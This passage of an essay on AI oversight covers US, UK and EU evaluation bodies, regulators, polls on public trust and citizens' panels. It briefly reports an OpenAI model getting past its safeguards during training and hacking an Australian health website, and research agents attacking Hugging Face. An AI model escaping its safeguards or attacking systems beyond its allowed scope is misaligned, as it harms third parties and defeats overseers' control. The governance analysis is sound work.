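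On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously for fear of repercussions for current staff. Critics told the AP that political appointees might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

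The White House didn't answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. In a statement that appears in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, it said that Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, has commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science and technology advisers, and will ensure "continued U.S. leadership" in the technology. In the statement, the White House neither denied the new arrangement nor promised that the centre can publish what it finds.

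The evidence for closer White House control is fairly good, since the October report quoted an official who defended the move. Nobody has shown that a politician changed a test result. But if the centre's staff wrote a critical report now, the people deciding whether to release it would work for a president who had promised not to slow the industry down. Even if those officials never interfered, readers could not confirm this, because the centre publishes nothing.

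AISI also answers to politicians, as the letter to Burnham shows. Unlike CAISI, it still publishes, including about its own failures. Neither body has the protections that many central banks and statistics offices have, such as a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss and a legal right to publish on a fixed schedule. Congress could give CAISI both without making it a regulator.

### The European AI Office

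The European Union has the strongest written powers of the three. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer has to test the model for dangers, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. If the AI Office suspects a problem, it can proceed as follows:

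1. It asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. If the tests reveal a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
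4. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses information, access or a required measure. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, and the office can then open an evaluation. This gives people outside the Commission a way to raise a danger that officials have missed or would rather not discuss. But the experts are part-time, and the panel can't issue orders itself.

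Expertise is a problem for the office too. Its staff has to cover many kinds of AI, and in 2025 the office sought outside contractors, for about €9 million, to help assess risks such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Contractors are a sensible way to get scarce skills quickly, but the office may have to compete with developers for the same few evaluators.

Developers that sign the code of practice agree to outside testing, which the Act doesn't explicitly require. A developer that claims it couldn't find a qualified evaluator has to show the AI Office that it looked for one. The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some less urgent harms.

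Meta refused to sign the code. It still has to obey the Act, but it can try to show in another way that it complies. The AI Office would then have to decide whether tests by Meta's own staff are good enough, and its decision would be an early sign of how seriously it takes outside evaluation.

Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers. Most of the AI Office's public work so far has been preparation, including guidelines and the code. Cases under similar laws have taken years. The Commission opened its first formal case under the EU's law on online platforms, against the social network X, in December 2023 and didn't impose a fine until December 2025. A fine under the AI Act by the end of 2026 would have been unusually quick.

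Timing also prevented an early test of the Act, because the attack on Hugging Face happened about three weeks before the enforcement powers began. The attack mostly involved an internal research model, and a developer could argue that the Act exempts such models, even if their agents attack a computer in Paris. The AI Office could still ask how the same developer controls the models it sells in Europe.

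### Regulators and legislatures

Some public bodies can investigate AI companies without knowing much about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that the agency had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand internal documents before it files a case. If a company advertised safeguards that it didn't use, the agency could sue for deception without proving that the model was dangerous.

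FTC investigations are usually confidential until the agency sues or settles, so the public may wait a long time for any findings. The agency's independence is also open to question. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025. Four days after the official confirmed the investigation, Trump named the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force* says that the force will work to keep the United States ahead in AI and will report to the president and his chief of staff. Ferguson therefore has to promote the success of the companies he is investigating.

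Congress is freer to ask awkward questions. In August members asked why the government's testing centre had stopped publishing its reports, which helped publicise a change officials had made quietly. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Committees can question executives in public and force companies to hand over documents. But the majority party controls most of these powers, and Democrats are about to take over, so Hawley's inquiry may depend on whether they want to continue it.

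Legislators can also get the views of the government's own experts disclosed. Burnham revealed AISI's conclusion at a parliamentary hearing, along with evidence that AI tools had assisted an attack on the government department that pays benefits and pensions. The committee got this information without needing to know how to test a model, because Burnham, as prime minister, had to appear before it and an expert body had already done the work.

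In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website of health statistics, a portal of the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Australia's inquiry into the breach can examine the government's own computers and question the officials who run them. That should show how the model got in and whether the website was poorly protected.

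To explain why the model attacked the site, the inquiry would need access to OpenAI's training records and the staff who designed the training, both mostly in the United States. Australian officials can ask for this access, and OpenAI has reason to cooperate because the Australian government buys software and writes laws. If OpenAI refused, Australia would probably have to rely on what American investigators or California's lawsuit against the company uncovered. Narayan has said a similar attack on Britain is "likely, if not inevitable", and British investigators would face the same difficulty.

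## What surveys and citizens' panels show

Companies and governments both say they oversee AI on the public's behalf, and pollsters have asked people whom they would rather rely on. The answers show which overseers people would accept, but provide very little evidence about which would prevent more harm, since hardly anyone who answers a poll has seen an AI evaluator at work. Public acceptance still has practical effects. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) argue in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that even a technically sound system of oversight may meet resistance if people distrust the institution that runs it.

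### Four in five Americans

After the November 2026 congressional elections, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slowed development. The figure comes from a Gallup poll taken from 25 April to 5 May 2025, more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Another 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11 per cent were unsure. Keeping the rules had the support of 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans.

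Wiblin's claim is accurate, but the question was very broad. It combined safety with data security, so someone who worried only about leaked medical records would count towards the 80 per cent. It also didn't name any particular rule, and it referred to "maintaining" rules although the United States had few federal rules on AI safety. Gallup surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026, but its summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), has no newer figure for this question.

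Other pollsters have found a similar preference for caution. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a Harris poll in which 77 per cent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time. In December 2025 Fox News found that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach. People who want caution may still disagree about who should enforce it.

### Whom people trust

Gallup also asked who should test AI systems before release, allowing more than one answer. Of those asked, 72 per cent chose independent experts, 48 per cent chose the government and 37 per cent chose the companies themselves.

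Two polls from June 2026 asked people to choose between the government and the companies. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, during the dispute between the government and Anthropic over a new model. It asked, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Thirty per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic, while 56 per cent said they didn't know enough about the situation. The survey also asked who should generally have the final say when the two sides disagree about safety.

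*AI Toplines* (2026), from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Respondents could choose between companies that "would develop and follow their own safety standards" and a federal government that would set the standards and check whether companies met them.

| Poll | Question | Companies | Government | Independent experts | Unsure |
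|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should test AI before release? | 37% | 48% | 72% | Not given |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who is more trusted to judge one model? | 14% | 30% | Not offered | 56% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say? | 15% | 49% | Not offered | 35% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Who should set and check standards? | 24% | 62% | Not offered | 14% |

The government ranks above the companies in every row, but that result depends on the question asked. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a spring 2026 poll in which 71 per cent trusted independent experts to govern AI, 61 per cent trusted technology companies, 51 per cent federal agencies and 37 per cent elected officials. People may trust a company's knowledge more than an agency's and still want the agency to have the final say when the two disagree. Fathom wants outside experts to have a formal role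 in oversight.

How pollsters list the options also affects the results. Fox News found that 28 per cent of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, ahead of state governments (26 per cent), Congress (24 per cent) and the president (11 per cent). Industry came first only because the poll split government into three options, which together drew 61 per cent.

Independent experts come first in both polls that offered them as a choice. This is encouraging for outside evaluators, but respondents may have understood "independent" in different ways. Someone who told Gallup they wanted independent experts might be unhappy if a company picked its own business partner, as Anthropic did with Faculty. Others might count the staff of a government institute as independent. These differences matter because the Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors behave very differently depending on who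 chooses them, who pays them and who checks their work.

Many people also have no firm opinion. In March and April 2025, a RAND survey asked 2,000 American adults who they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. In their analysis of the survey, Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people who gave that answer may have distrusted every option.

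Polls that don't offer "unsure" as an answer can hide how many people are undecided. Verasight found that 89 per cent supported compulsory review by independent evaluators before release, but people could only answer "support" or "oppose". When it asked who should have the final say and offered "unsure" as an answer, a third chose it.

Support for rules can also go with distrust of the government that would enforce them. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults and found that 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans. Yet Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), based on a February survey, reports that Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI.

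The most likely reason is that a Republican was president. If so, trust in a government overseer could change with each election, even if its staff and tests stayed the same. Many people are sceptical of companies too. In Verasight's survey, 43 per cent thought the rules that AI companies propose are mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they are mainly meant to protect the public.

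### What specialists recommend

Specialists know better than most voters what an audit involves, but many of them work for organisations that would carry out or undergo one. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, chosen for their knowledge rather than at random. Of the 92 invited, 51 replied (55.4 per cent). In April and May 2023, they rated 50 practices that leading AI companies might adopt, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

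| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The company assesses risks before release | 1.9 |
| A third party audits the model | 1.8 |
| The company notifies a government body before release | 0.9 |
| Other AI companies scrutinise the model | 0.7 |

Of the experts surveyed, 98 per cent agreed with the first two practices, and a majority supported 49 of the 50. They didn't have to choose between internal and outside checks, and they mostly wanted both.

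The rating for government is hard to interpret because the question was about notifying officials, not letting them test the model. An expert might have scored it low because notification alone achieves little. The experts were lukewarm about scrutiny by competitors, which is a clearer warning for anyone who wants an AI version of INPO, the nuclear industry body whose inspections include experts from other companies.

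Experts who worked at AI companies rated the 50 practices more favourably on average (1.54) than academics did (1.16). This shows that people inside the companies don't reject oversight on principle. But respondents to an anonymous survey don't have to act on their answers, and three years later OpenAI's first contracts with embedded evaluators were far narrower than its chief executive had promised.

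A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), asked 76 specialists about 27 ways to reduce risk. Third-party audits before release were again among the best rated, along with companies' own risk assessments and incident reporting. In their comments, however, several specialists pointed out that many risks have no standard test, that an audit can be flawed or biased, and that tests before release may not predict what happens afterwards. Some thought governments might not be the ideal auditors because they lacked AI expertise.

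That doubt was reasonable in 2024, when Britain's AISI was about a year old, but it now applies much more to the underfunded American centre. The specialists were also predicting how well audits would work, and neither survey could draw on experience from 2026, when evaluators first worked inside AI companies.

### How a citizens' panel works

More than half of the people in Verasight's survey said they didn't know enough to judge the dispute over Anthropic's model. A citizens' panel tries to solve this problem by giving a small group of ordinary people time and information before asking for their views.

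In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and health researchers in Manchester held two such panels, called citizens' juries. They wanted to know when people would accept an AI system that was more accurate but couldn't explain its decisions. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues describe the juries in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). The process had four stages:

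1. **Selection.** The organisers recruited 18 people for each jury, with a mix of backgrounds that broadly reflected the population. Many other panels start by writing to randomly chosen households and then pick a balanced group from those who volunteer.
2. **Briefing.** Each jury met for five days. Specialists explained the technology and the law, and the jurors could question them.
3. **Deliberation.** The jurors discussed four imaginary uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to transplant patients, screening job applications and offering rehabilitation to offenders.
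4. **Recommendation.** For each use, the jurors decided whether accuracy or explanation mattered more, and gave their reasons.

In the two medical cases, the jurors put accuracy first because it could save lives. For job applicants and offenders, they thought an explanation was at least as important as accuracy, partly because it would help people challenge unfair decisions.

The juries' answers weren't binding, but they did influence the regulator. In 2020 it published guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, advising organisations to consider the setting when they decide how to explain an AI decision. A hospital with an urgent case may need a different approach from an employer. The guidance isn't legally binding either, and the regulator had also consulted industry, so it is hard to tell how much the juries changed for patients or job applicants.

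Organisers strongly influence a panel by choosing its question. Here they told the jurors that more accurate systems would explain less. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued the same year that this trade-off often doesn't exist, and that a simple system whose reasoning people can follow may be just as accurate. If she is right, the jurors thought carefully about a choice they might not have needed to make.

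Anthropic tried a quicker method in 2023, when it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for its AI model, Claude. They did not get the kind of briefing the juries had. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, but the company decided which of the public's principles to use in Claude. In 2024 it said it had added one, on respect for disability rights.

### Facts and acceptable risk

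The British juries relied on an old division of labour, in which experts explain the facts and the public decides what to accept. In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, similarly recommended that agencies distinguish clearly between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it.

Americans seem to want debate on AI policy to cover both science and the public's values. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how much of the future debate should focus on each. On average, respondents gave 57 per cent to science and 42 per cent to values.

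Here is an invented example of how the division could work. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that an agency can choose between two pass marks for its safety test. The strict mark catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models but also holds back 40 per cent of the safe ones. The lenient mark catches 60 per cent of the dangerous models and holds back 10 per cent of the safe ones.

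| Per 100 models | Strict pass mark | Lenient pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released | 0.5 | 2 |
| Safe models held back | 38 | 9.5 |

The strict pass mark keeps 1.5 more dangerous models off the market but holds back 28.5 more safe ones. It is therefore the better choice if releasing a dangerous model is more than 19 times (28.5 divided by 1.5) as bad as holding back a safe one. Experts can calculate this threshold, but the public should judge whether the harm exceeds it, because experts have no special authority on that question.

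Before experts can fill in the table, they have to make value judgements about what counts as dangerous, which harms to test for and how hard to push the model. A test of whether a model can help a trained biologist make a weapon will give different results from one that uses beginners. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued more generally in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists never have complete proof, so they must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be.

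For example, AISI's decision to give AI agents open internet access in its July tests exposed people outside AISI to risk without giving them a say, though it may have looked like a technical choice about how to run an experiment.

Rudner's objection shows that facts and values can't be strictly separated, but it doesn't mean that the public should design the tests. *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 National Research Council report, recommended a middle course in which the people affected are involved from the start, while experts are still deciding what to study. A citizens' panel on AI could choose which harms matter most and which mistakes it would rather risk. Experts would then build the tests and show how the results change under other reasonable assumptions. Members of the public can also sit on the expert body, as they did on the recombinant DNA committee, and parliamentary inquiries can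 question the body's choices afterwards.

An elected legislature, or an agency answerable to it, should set the pass mark before anyone knows which models will fail. Otherwise a company with a finished model and impatient investors will argue for a lenient pass mark. An agency can publish the level of danger that would block a release and still keep the test questions secret.
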